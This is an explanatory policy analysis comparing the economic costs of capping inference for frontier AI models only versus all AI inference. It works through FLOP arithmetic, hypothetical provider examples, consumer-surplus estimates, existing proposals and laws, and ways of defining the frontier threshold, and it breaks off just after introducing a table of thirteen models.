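# Limiting Only Frontier AI Models or All AI Inference: What Each Would Cost

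## What it means to cap AI inference, and how the cost is counted

A cap on AI inference is a legal limit on running trained AI models. Current rules mostly cover training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the main compute thresholds in law and policy and found that all of them apply to training and none puts an obligation on inference. An inference cap would instead limit how much a model may produce, how fast it may produce it, or whether anyone may run it at all. Governments could cap only the few most powerful models, or they could cap every AI workload, from chatbots to spam filters. Much of the difference in cost arises because a narrow cap leaves users other models to fall back on, while a broad one may not.

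### Running a model

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts well. Inference happens when a user sends a prompt and the trained model computes a response. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually set prices per million tokens.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. A cap can limit either the amount of work, measured in FLOP, or its speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the two measures to the distance a car has travelled and how fast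 it is going.

For an ordinary language model, inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, the rule that Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds on:

FLOP used ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion FLOP per token, and one with 70 billion needs about 140 billion. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and a single inference takes 3 × 10¹¹, so a trillion inferences would use as much compute as the training run. A single request is negligible, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use far more compute on inference than its developer used on training.

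Prices follow this arithmetic only loosely. In the 2024 market data that Erdil reports, a provider charged 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 90 cents for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's price was four and a half times as high, though it needs nearly nine times as much computation per token. Some newer models also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) lists one that activates 22 billion parameters per token and sells at 20 cents per million input tokens, the same price another provider charges for ordinary models of 4 to 16 billion parameters.

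The number of tokens per task varies even more. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of similar size (20 to 36 billion parameters) on the same 2,993 medical requests, using the same two chips. The cheapest model cost $0.11 to run and the most expensive cost $3.47, largely because the most expensive one wrote long chains of reasoning, producing 3.4 million output tokens compared with 0.4 million for the cheapest. A limit counted in tokens would therefore restrict different models than a limit counted in FLOP or dollars.

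Large and small models often share the same machines. Training a large model takes thousands of chips connected by very fast links, while efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). One building can therefore hold many groups of chips, each with a different model loaded, and operators change the mix as demand shifts. *SageServe* (2025) describes a cloud fleet that serves four language models across three regions and shifts capacity between them. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) examined traffic records from two commercial providers and a model-comparison site. On average, 23% to 50% of the models were active at any moment, and the active set changed 54 to 766 times an hour.

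If a cap bars a frontier model from using certain chips, those chips can serve smaller models almost immediately. But large and small models often work inside the same product. Yu and colleagues found that large general models did the central reasoning while small ones handled side jobs such as checking or tool use. Stopping the large model would therefore also remove some of the small models' traffic.

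### The two caps on one provider

A frontier-only cap limits inference for frontier models, meaning those above a stated threshold of training compute or capability. Any model below the threshold is a sub-threshold model, whether it is small, specialised, old or open-weight (free for anyone to download and run). A universal cap limits all AI inference. Either cap changes behaviour only if it is binding, meaning set below the amount of inference people would otherwise use.

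Take an imaginary provider with three models. Every number here is an assumption, and the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token | Tokens a day | Price per million tokens | Revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 × 10²⁶ | 400 billion | 10 billion | $10 | $100,000 |
| Medium | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 billion | 20 billion | $1 | $20,000 |
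| Small | 10²⁴ | 10 billion | 70 billion | $0.10 | $7,000 |

Only Large is a frontier model. It accounts for 10% of the tokens, 60% of the computing and 79% of the revenue, and any of these could reasonably be used as the frontier share of the business. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, Medium would also count as frontier, and the frontier share of revenue would rise to 94%.

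Suppose the government sets each cap at zero. The frontier-only cap shuts down Large, which brings in $100,000 a day, while Medium and Small keep running. If half of Large's tokens move to Medium at Medium's price, the provider recovers $5,000 and ends up $95,000 a day worse off. It has plenty of spare chips to serve the users who switch. Under the universal cap, all three models shut down, so the provider loses the full $127,000 a day and users have no model to switch to.

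A partial cap on all inference can cost less revenue than a partial cap on frontier models alone, even though it cuts off far more use. Halving Large's output removes $50,000 a day before any users move. Halving the provider's total tokens may remove only $5,000, because the provider can choose what to drop and will drop 50 billion of Small's cheap tokens first. If the government counts FLOP instead, the provider loses least at these prices by shutting Medium and Small entirely and cutting Large by about a sixth, which removes $43,250. Whether the universal cap is the cheaper policy depends on how much the lost use was worth to users.

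### Volume, speed and permission

A ceiling on total volume limits how many tokens, FLOP or chip-hours a provider or country may use in a given period. The caps in the example above were of this kind. A government can also impose a ceiling indirectly by limiting the supply of chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, defines AI chips to include those for inference as well as training.

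A speed cap restricts how fast each system may work, but not how many systems run. Suppose the limit is 10¹³ FLOP/s for all the computing behind a single user's task. Large could then write at most 25 tokens a second, and Small 1,000. Someone chatting with Large would barely notice, since 25 tokens a second is faster than most people read. But if a company ran a hundred copies of Large on one software project, each copy would slow to one token every four seconds. A speed cap that applies to every model can therefore restrict almost nothing but large models and automated work.

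A cap on speed need not reduce the amount of AI that people buy. Providers save money by answering many requests together, because they can then read the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. Faster replies use the chips less efficiently. In Erdil's simplified model, a token from a large model at the highest attainable speed costs about three times the arithmetic minimum. Slower service can therefore be cheaper, but it is worse for users who need quick replies.

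A ban or a licence applies to particular models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an authority that approves inference with a named 70-billion-parameter model on a named type of server, with chips that can run nothing else. A list of forbidden models is a frontier-only cap if it names only frontier models, whereas a list of permitted models restricts every model not on it, including small specialised systems whose owners never thought to apply. Until the authority has processed the applications, a list of permitted models works much like a universal cap.

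All of these have been proposed in some form. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the policies in eight proposed international agreements, including chip production caps, limits on chips' FLOP rate, and licensing.

### Four things called "cost"

Lost revenue is the easiest cost to find, because companies or journalists report sales, but it is also the least informative. When a customer stops paying $20 a month for a service, the provider loses $20 that the customer keeps. Society loses the value of the service minus the cost of the resources used to supply it.

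Lost profit is a closer measure. It is lost revenue minus the expenses the provider no longer has, which depend on how suddenly the cap arrives. Zhuang and colleagues put the cost of owning and running one Nvidia A800 data-centre chip at just under $0.80 an hour. About $0.64 of that is the purchase price spread over three years, and only $0.08 is electricity. A provider that had to switch off such a chip tomorrow would save little more than the electricity, so its lost profit would be nearly as large as its lost revenue unless it could use the chip for something else. With a few years' notice, it would buy fewer chips and save the purchase price too.

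Consumer surplus is what users would have been willing to pay for a service beyond what they do pay. A cheap service can carry a great deal of it. Compare two invented services over a month:

| | Translation tool | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 50 |
| Price per user | $5 | $200 |
| Worth to each user | $60 | $220 |
| Cost of serving each user | $1 | $120 |
| Revenue | $5,000 | $10,000 |
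| Profit | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $55,000 | $1,000 |

By revenue, a ban on the research assistant costs twice as much as a ban on the translation tool. By profit the two bans cost the same. Add profit to consumer surplus, which is the usual economic measure of welfare, and losing the translation tool costs $59,000 against $5,000. (A frontier service could just as well be the one with the large surplus.)

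Real services seem to resemble the translation tool. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each of about 1,900 US users of AI chatbots a hypothetical payment, drawn at random between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month. They calculated an average value of $124.50 per user per month from the share who refused at each price. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year as of March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026.

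These estimates are based on what people said they would choose, so they deserve some suspicion. The median user in March would have given up the tools for about $11, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for much of the total. A quarter of the respondents had access to a paid subscription, but Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found in card records covering 174 million US consumers that only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Employers' subscriptions explain part of that gap, but the survey probably also drew in unusually keen users, which would raise the average. However, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the researchers counted no valuation above that amount, which would lower the average.

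The comparison with revenue also needs care, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues set their US surplus against $14.2 billion, a worldwide forecast of consumer spending for 2025 that leaves out what businesses pay. Collis offers a better match for 2024 because both figures are for the United States. The surplus is $97 billion and revenue is roughly $7 billion, which would mean that about 93% of the gains went to users. That would be consistent with older technologies. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his figure as about 2.2%. Even if the surveys overstate the surplus several times over, revenue would still understate what users would lose.

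The fourth cost is lost output in the firms that use AI, such as software that ships later or claims that take longer to process. It could be the largest of the four, and it is the hardest to estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on productivity looks small so far. Forecasts of that effect vary widely. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known papers from 2024 that use the same formula but reach very different conclusions because their inputs differ.

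The four costs overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice. Profit is already part of revenue, and a firm's payments for AI are both an expense to the firm and revenue to the provider. The user surveys also include some of the value of AI at work, since nearly half of the March respondents used it for their jobs.

### What would survive without frontier models

The surplus estimates come from asking people to give up every AI tool at once, so they roughly measure what consumers would lose under a universal cap set at zero. They are much too large for a frontier-only cap, which would still let people use models below the threshold.

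Suppose the translation tool has a rival, built on another model, that costs the same $5 but is worth $55 to each user instead of $60. If a ban removes only the first tool and everyone switches, users lose $5 each, or $5,000 a month. If the ban removes both, they lose the whole $55,000, eleven times as much.

The central question is how much of the revenue and value of AI serving would remain without frontier models, which depends largely on two fractions. The diversion share is the fraction of blocked frontier use that moves to sub-threshold models instead of disappearing. The retained value is the fraction of a task's value that remains when a sub-threshold model does it. If both are high, users lose far less under a frontier-only cap than under a universal one, even if frontier models bring in most of the revenue. No published study appears to have compared the two caps directly, so any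 comparison has to combine measured figures with estimates and assumptions, and should label each.

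## Which limit existing proposals and laws contain

Most published plans for slowing AI would limit training but let companies keep serving their existing models. Hardly any would cap inference directly, either for frontier models alone or for all models. Several would restrict it indirectly, for example by allowing only approved models or halting data centre construction, and some of these measures would affect small models as much as large ones.

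### Aguirre's two ceilings

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two hard limits on AI in use. No AI output could have more than 10²⁷ FLOP of computing behind it, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Governments could adjust these starting values. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that nobody could control. He accepts that computing is a very imperfect proxy for capability, but regulators can measure it and would need only a handful of large companies to cooperate in checking it.

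The speed limit equals roughly 100,000 H100s running at full speed. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Aguirre treats 1,000 H100s as equal to about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would put the limit at about 10,000 B200s. As chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach the limit, and he lists this among the plan's drawbacks.

Under this limit, a model that needs 400 billion FLOP per token, like the imaginary provider's Large, could generate 250 million tokens a second, far more than a single task needs. Whether the limit restricts a provider therefore depends on what counts as one system.

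*Compute accounting technical details*, the appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, counts every computation that could have changed a given output. Two strangers' unrelated requests to the same chatbot therefore count separately, even on shared machines, because neither one's computing can affect the other's answer. A thousand copies of a model that exchange messages while working on one project count together. The appendix also offers a shortcut for a model that serves requests at a steady rate, which treats its speed as approximately that of the whole cluster running it. Under the shortcut, a popular chatbot on a single cluster of 150,000 H100s would exceed the limit even if every request came from a different customer. A regulator would have to choose between the two methods. The first restricts only huge joint efforts, which seems closer to what Aguirre intends. The shortcut also restricts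 the size of an ordinary service.

The 10²⁷ FLOP limit covers training and inference together. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have 10²⁶ left for any one output, and a system running at the maximum speed would use that up in under twelve days. When an output builds on earlier AI outputs, Aguirre counts their computation too, but only back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. An ordinary conversation would therefore stay far below the limit, but a large group of AI agents working unattended for weeks might come near it.

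Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Keep the Future Human adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. If the imaginary Medium had been distilled from a model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap would bar Medium too, although its own training took only 2 × 10²⁵. A frontier-only cap with this counting rule would remove some of the models that users would otherwise fall back on.

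Aguirre's plan prohibits both training and deployment above either ceiling until an international agreement lifts it. When he wrote, no trained model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP, so the total limit would not have removed any model from the market. He would also regulate models below the ceilings according to how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. A model strong in one of these might need a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough, before deployment. A model strong in two would need both a safety case and independent audits. These rules work like a licence and could restrict models that no compute cap would cover.

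He argues that the world would lose surprisingly little. Smaller models would still need huge numbers of chips, and companies would work on making those models better and more specialised. He concedes that some medical advances would take longer. He does not estimate the loss, and his argument is stronger for a limit set above current products than for one they already reach.

Aguirre himself raises the main technical objection, which is that better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing required fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI followed the same path, a capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 10²⁵ five years later. The government would then have to keep lowering the limit, and each time the limit would cover more of the models people use for everyday work.

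### Plans that stop training but allow serving

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would not limit the amount of inference on existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and all of them could stay in service. The treaty's commentary gives running existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use of AI chips. Developers could also modify existing models, using at most 10²³ FLOP in each further training run.

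The treaty's limits on a model therefore depend partly on when it was trained. A company could keep serving an old model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP but could not train a new one with 2 × 10²⁴. Treating the 10²⁴ threshold as a limit on serving would greatly overstate the treaty's first-year cost.

The treaty would still set conditions on serving models. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Aguirre's stricter checks start at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a cluster about 60 times as large. Big data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors could also slow the chips or the connections between them so that inference looks different from training, which could make serving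 slower or more expensive. Finally, the treaty's governing council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest expansion, leaving all AI services to compete for a nearly fixed supply.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives two reasons for sparing inference. It describes its draft's more permissive design as an attempt to keep valuable inference on existing models, and it says that controlling inference would require more invasive measures than controlling training. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI adds that a limit set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused, that one set too high would be very dangerous, and that nobody knows how high is too high. It chose 10²⁴ as a deliberately cautious guess, below the frontier models of the time, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense.

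A working paper released in October 2026 proposes building the distinction between training and inference into chips. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, two of its more than two dozen authors, explained the plan to Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. The new chips could run existing models efficiently but would be of no practical use for training new ones. Governments could also have the chips run only approved models that had met safety standards. Three of the paper's authors add in Mint that older chips capable of training would be phased out once production of inference-only chips had grown.

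This "hardwired pause" would mainly restrict which models people may run, while letting total inference keep growing. At first the older chips could still run other models, but after the phase-out a hospital might need official approval to use its own small diagnostic model. The burden on users of small models would depend on how quickly and cheaply the authority approved those models.

Some of the new chips would have an approved model's parameters built into the circuits. Mint's article says that such chips already exist, but that companies replace frontier models too often for them to be attractive, which a pause would change. This matters for comparing caps because a chip with one model built in cannot switch to another. A provider that loses permission to run a frontier model today can load smaller ones on the same machines, but with these chips it could no longer use the machines.

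The three authors also warn that developers of frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it. Monopoly pricing would lead some users to give up the service, even if no models were switched off.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes four options, the first of which is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to spend all their computing on inference for outside customers, which the proposal calls a minimum external inference allocation of 100%. This rule could increase inference, since it sets a minimum rather than a cap.

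A lower floor would work the same way. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the floor is 70% (both numbers are invented). It must use at least 70,000 chips for customers, which leaves at most 30,000 for training and for its own use of its models. The rule therefore indirectly caps inference inside the company, including by any AI systems that help with its research. Customers would lose nothing at first and might pay less. The rule would hold back the developer's research, and people would lose the better models that research would have produced.

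A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that no American statute mentions compute allocation, so a federal agency could not order it unless Congress passed a new law. The reader doubts that Congress could do so in time.

These plans all leave current sales mostly alone. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, does not expect a training pause to slow growth materially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

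### Why a training limit might still stop inference

An exemption for inference works only if inspectors can tell inference from training. If they cannot, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. According to the commentary, inspectors would probably need continuous on-site access until secure monitoring technology exists, and two to five years is a reasonable estimate for developing it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes switching chips off as a last resort between rival states that do not trust each other's monitoring, and notes that it would end the economic benefits of continued inference.

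That would amount to a universal cap of zero on the affected chips. A fair estimate of the treaty's cost should include some chance of this happening. If there were a one-in-ten chance that countries had to switch off half of their AI chips for a year, the expected cost would include at most a twentieth of the yearly cost of a complete shutdown. It would probably include less, because owners would keep their most valuable services running on the remaining chips.

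The exemption also depends on existing models not being dangerous to run. MIRI made this judgement about the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. Companies have since released much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governance would have to focus on inference if dangerous systems already exist.

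*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement that permits inference on existing models. If a model can do prohibited research, automated classifiers would examine all its inputs and outputs. Inference needs relatively few chips, so the monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It would block very little ordinary use, but it would add expense to every request and raise privacy concerns. Some customers, such as law firms, might stop using AI for confidential work.

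Governments could also decide who may use a model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that the United States and its partners restrict which queries can be run, at what scale and by whom. The aim is to make export controls harder for adversaries to evade, since any single control will eventually fail. Most of the lost use would then be abroad, so an estimate that counted only American users would miss it.

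### Limits on new data centres

In the current American debate, the proposal closest to a universal cap is to stop the growth of computing capacity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. They say it would stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. The job losses would come largely from companies using AI, so they are a reason to limit inference as well as training.

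The bill would let existing data centres keep running, so it would limit growth but leave current services in place. How much it limited growth would depend on whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts as construction. A state that stopped connecting new data centres to the grid would similarly limit growth within its borders, though developers could build elsewhere.

Neither measure mentions model size, but they would not affect all models equally. Suppose the imaginary provider's chips are already fully used, demand for all three models doubles, and the provider cannot add chips. At current prices, Large earns $25 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Medium and Small each earn $10. The provider would earn most by giving all its capacity to Large, leaving none for users of Medium and Small. It would then earn $167,500 a day, which is more than the $127,000 it earned before but less than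 the $254,000 it would have earned with twice the chips.

In reality, the prices of the smaller models would rise, and the provider would resume serving them once those prices were at least two and a half times as high as before. The example still shows that a limit on all computing can push out cheap uses first, including some with a large consumer surplus.

The *Washington Free Beacon* article is hostile to the bill and doubts that international limits would hold. Its main evidence is that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified. The article does not show how many would have acquired them without the treaty, which weakens the comparison. But if foreign data centres kept expanding, some American demand would move to them, and the domestic cost would exceed the worldwide one.

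### Laws in force and bills before Congress

Laws that use compute thresholds mostly attach duties to developing a model. A reader's comment under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post lists the two best-known thresholds: 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, and 10²⁶ for a "frontier model" under California's SB 53. These are 10 and 100 times MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴. Both count training compute, so how much inference a model later does doesn't affect whether it meets the threshold.

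A threshold can still affect where inference happens. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era American export regulation, covered the parameters of models above a compute threshold. As Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, companies could not export these parameters to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or its closest partners could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Running a model requires its parameters, so the rule in effect limited where companies could serve frontier models. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration is not enforcing the rule.

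American officials have nonetheless used export law to restrict access to a frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and took it offline by that Friday, after a private letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access. McGuire describes the restriction as covering access from other countries or by foreign nationals inside the United States. Concern about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted it. This was a frontier-only limit on inference, though it applied to one named model and involved no compute threshold. Americans also lost access to the model, although the restriction did not formally prohibit their use.

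Two bills would give officials or companies clearer procedures for shutting down AI. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed that AI companies report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, contains an emergency shutdown authority. Its full licensing scheme applies only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi.

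Unlike a compute threshold, which applies to models, a revenue threshold applies to companies. If a government used a revenue threshold to cap inference, the cap could cover every small model that a large company serves but miss a powerful open-weight model hosted by a small company. The share of revenue that comes from frontier models would then be a poor measure of what the cap removes.

The table lists the main proposals and laws by what they would do to inference.

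| Proposal or law | Scope | Threshold | Existing models | Nearest type of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings in Keep the Future Human | Each AI output and system | 10²⁷ FLOP in total; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | May run below both ceilings, subject to safety rules | Frontier-only |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Training, research and AI chips | Training banned above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored from 10²² | May run under monitoring; chips off if inspectors cannot verify their use | None at first; universal if verification fails |
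| Hardwired pause, as described in Nautilus | Chip production and frontier training | List of approved models | Approved models may run | Permitted list |
| First option of the AI Futures Project | Frontier companies' use of computing | 100% for outside customers | May run, probably in larger volume | None for customers; a cap on internal use |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New AI computing capacity | None based on the model | May run on existing capacity | Universal, on growth |
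| EU AI Act and California's SB 53 | Developers' duties | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP of training | No limit on serving | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule (not enforced) | Export and storage of parameters | Training compute | May run in permitted places | Frontier-only, by location |
| Export letter on Claude Fable 5 | Foreign access to one model | None; names the model | Anthropic took it offline | Frontier-only |
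| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large AI companies | Company revenue and AI spending | May run unless officials use the emergency power | Depends on the order |

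## Deciding which models count as frontier

A frontier-only cap needs a rule for which models it covers, and that rule can affect the cost more than the size of the cap does. A government could set the threshold at a fixed amount of training compute, a score on capability tests, or some distance behind the best current model. If the threshold is low enough, nearly every commercial language model counts as frontier, and the cap costs almost as much as one on all AI inference. If it is very high, the cap covers only a handful of products from a few companies.

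### A fixed amount of training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text its developer used can estimate its training compute. Besides the two FLOP per parameter and token that inference takes, training needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computing again. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, therefore use this approximation:

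Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has released a model, V4-Pro, that falls almost exactly on the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 34 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach 10²⁵. But the formula covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training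 for Grok 4. With the same split, V4-Pro would have used nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek (2026) gives the model's size in its official documentation but not its training compute.

The formula can also be wrong for new designs. Willison (2026) reports that GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs a group of its layers several times for each token, which deepens the network without adding parameters. If every layer ran twice, an estimate based on the parameter count would be about half the true amount of computation.

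Leading American companies publish even less. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated only nine of these estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10²⁵ but could not confidently rule them out.

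This uncertainty is a bigger problem for estimating the cost of a cap than for enforcing one, because a regulator could order developers to report their figures. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and reporting would not solve that problem. MIRI cites research estimating that the compute needed falls by about two-thirds each year. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from 2024, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the estimate for V4-Pro, which came out almost two years later and is probably stronger. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Llama but might miss V4-Pro.

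A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI counted two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of capability. That would mean raising the threshold regularly.

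### A capability score

Test scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they are less precise than they look. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 for late 2025 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4). The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.9 (149.8 to 156.6). A threshold of 153 would have covered Pro but not Flash, although the scores were too uncertain to show reliably which model was more capable. A threshold of 150 would have covered both, so a capability rule can easily include a company's cheaper models.

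A model's score also depends on its reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models by a company that tests them, lists GLM-5.3 at its "max" setting and Mistral Large 4 at "high". At a lower setting, the same model writes less reasoning and usually scores lower. If the law did not specify the setting, a provider could have its model tested at a low setting and sell it at a high one. The law would also have to specify the version of the test. The company's index, now at version 5.0.1, combines nine evaluations, and replacing one of them could move a model across the threshold even if the model had not changed.

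MIRI prefers compute thresholds because nobody can test a model until after its training, when it may be too late. This objection to testing is much weaker for a cap on inference, because the model already exists and the regulator can test it before the developer offers it to customers. The developer's own use of the model in the meantime remains a danger.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure somewhere between compute and capability. The better a model predicts text it has not seen, the lower its log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can monitor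 their models better.

Perplexity has two weaknesses as a basis for a cap. First, it may not allow comparisons between companies, an objection from Microsoft's AI chief reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which other developers presumably cannot see. Second, OpenAI took its measurements before reinforcement learning and any extra reasoning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's figure fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. During the slower period, OpenAI went from the first ChatGPT to models that reason at length, a change that a perplexity threshold would have picked up little of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity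 as a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right.

### A distance from the best model

A relative threshold moves as the best models improve. It could cover every model within ten points of the top score, or every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would have covered 6 of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, while a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covered all 25.

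If the threshold is set relative to the leading models, older models drop below it as the leading models improve, and users regain access to them. This stops the cap from spreading to more of the market each year. But a model the government considered too dangerous in 2026 could also become legal in 2028 merely because stronger models existed.

If the cap is a ban, a relative rule would have to compare each model with the best one anyone has trained, whether or not anyone may run it. If it compared models only with those on sale, then once the government banned the best models, the next group would become the best on sale and be banned too, and so on down to the weakest.

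### Thirteen models under each rule

The table below sorts thirteen models available in late 2026. The closed models come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and, for Meta's small Muse Ember, ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). Artificial Analysis supplies the scores and active parameter counts for most of the open-weight models. The score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* and may be from a different version of the index.

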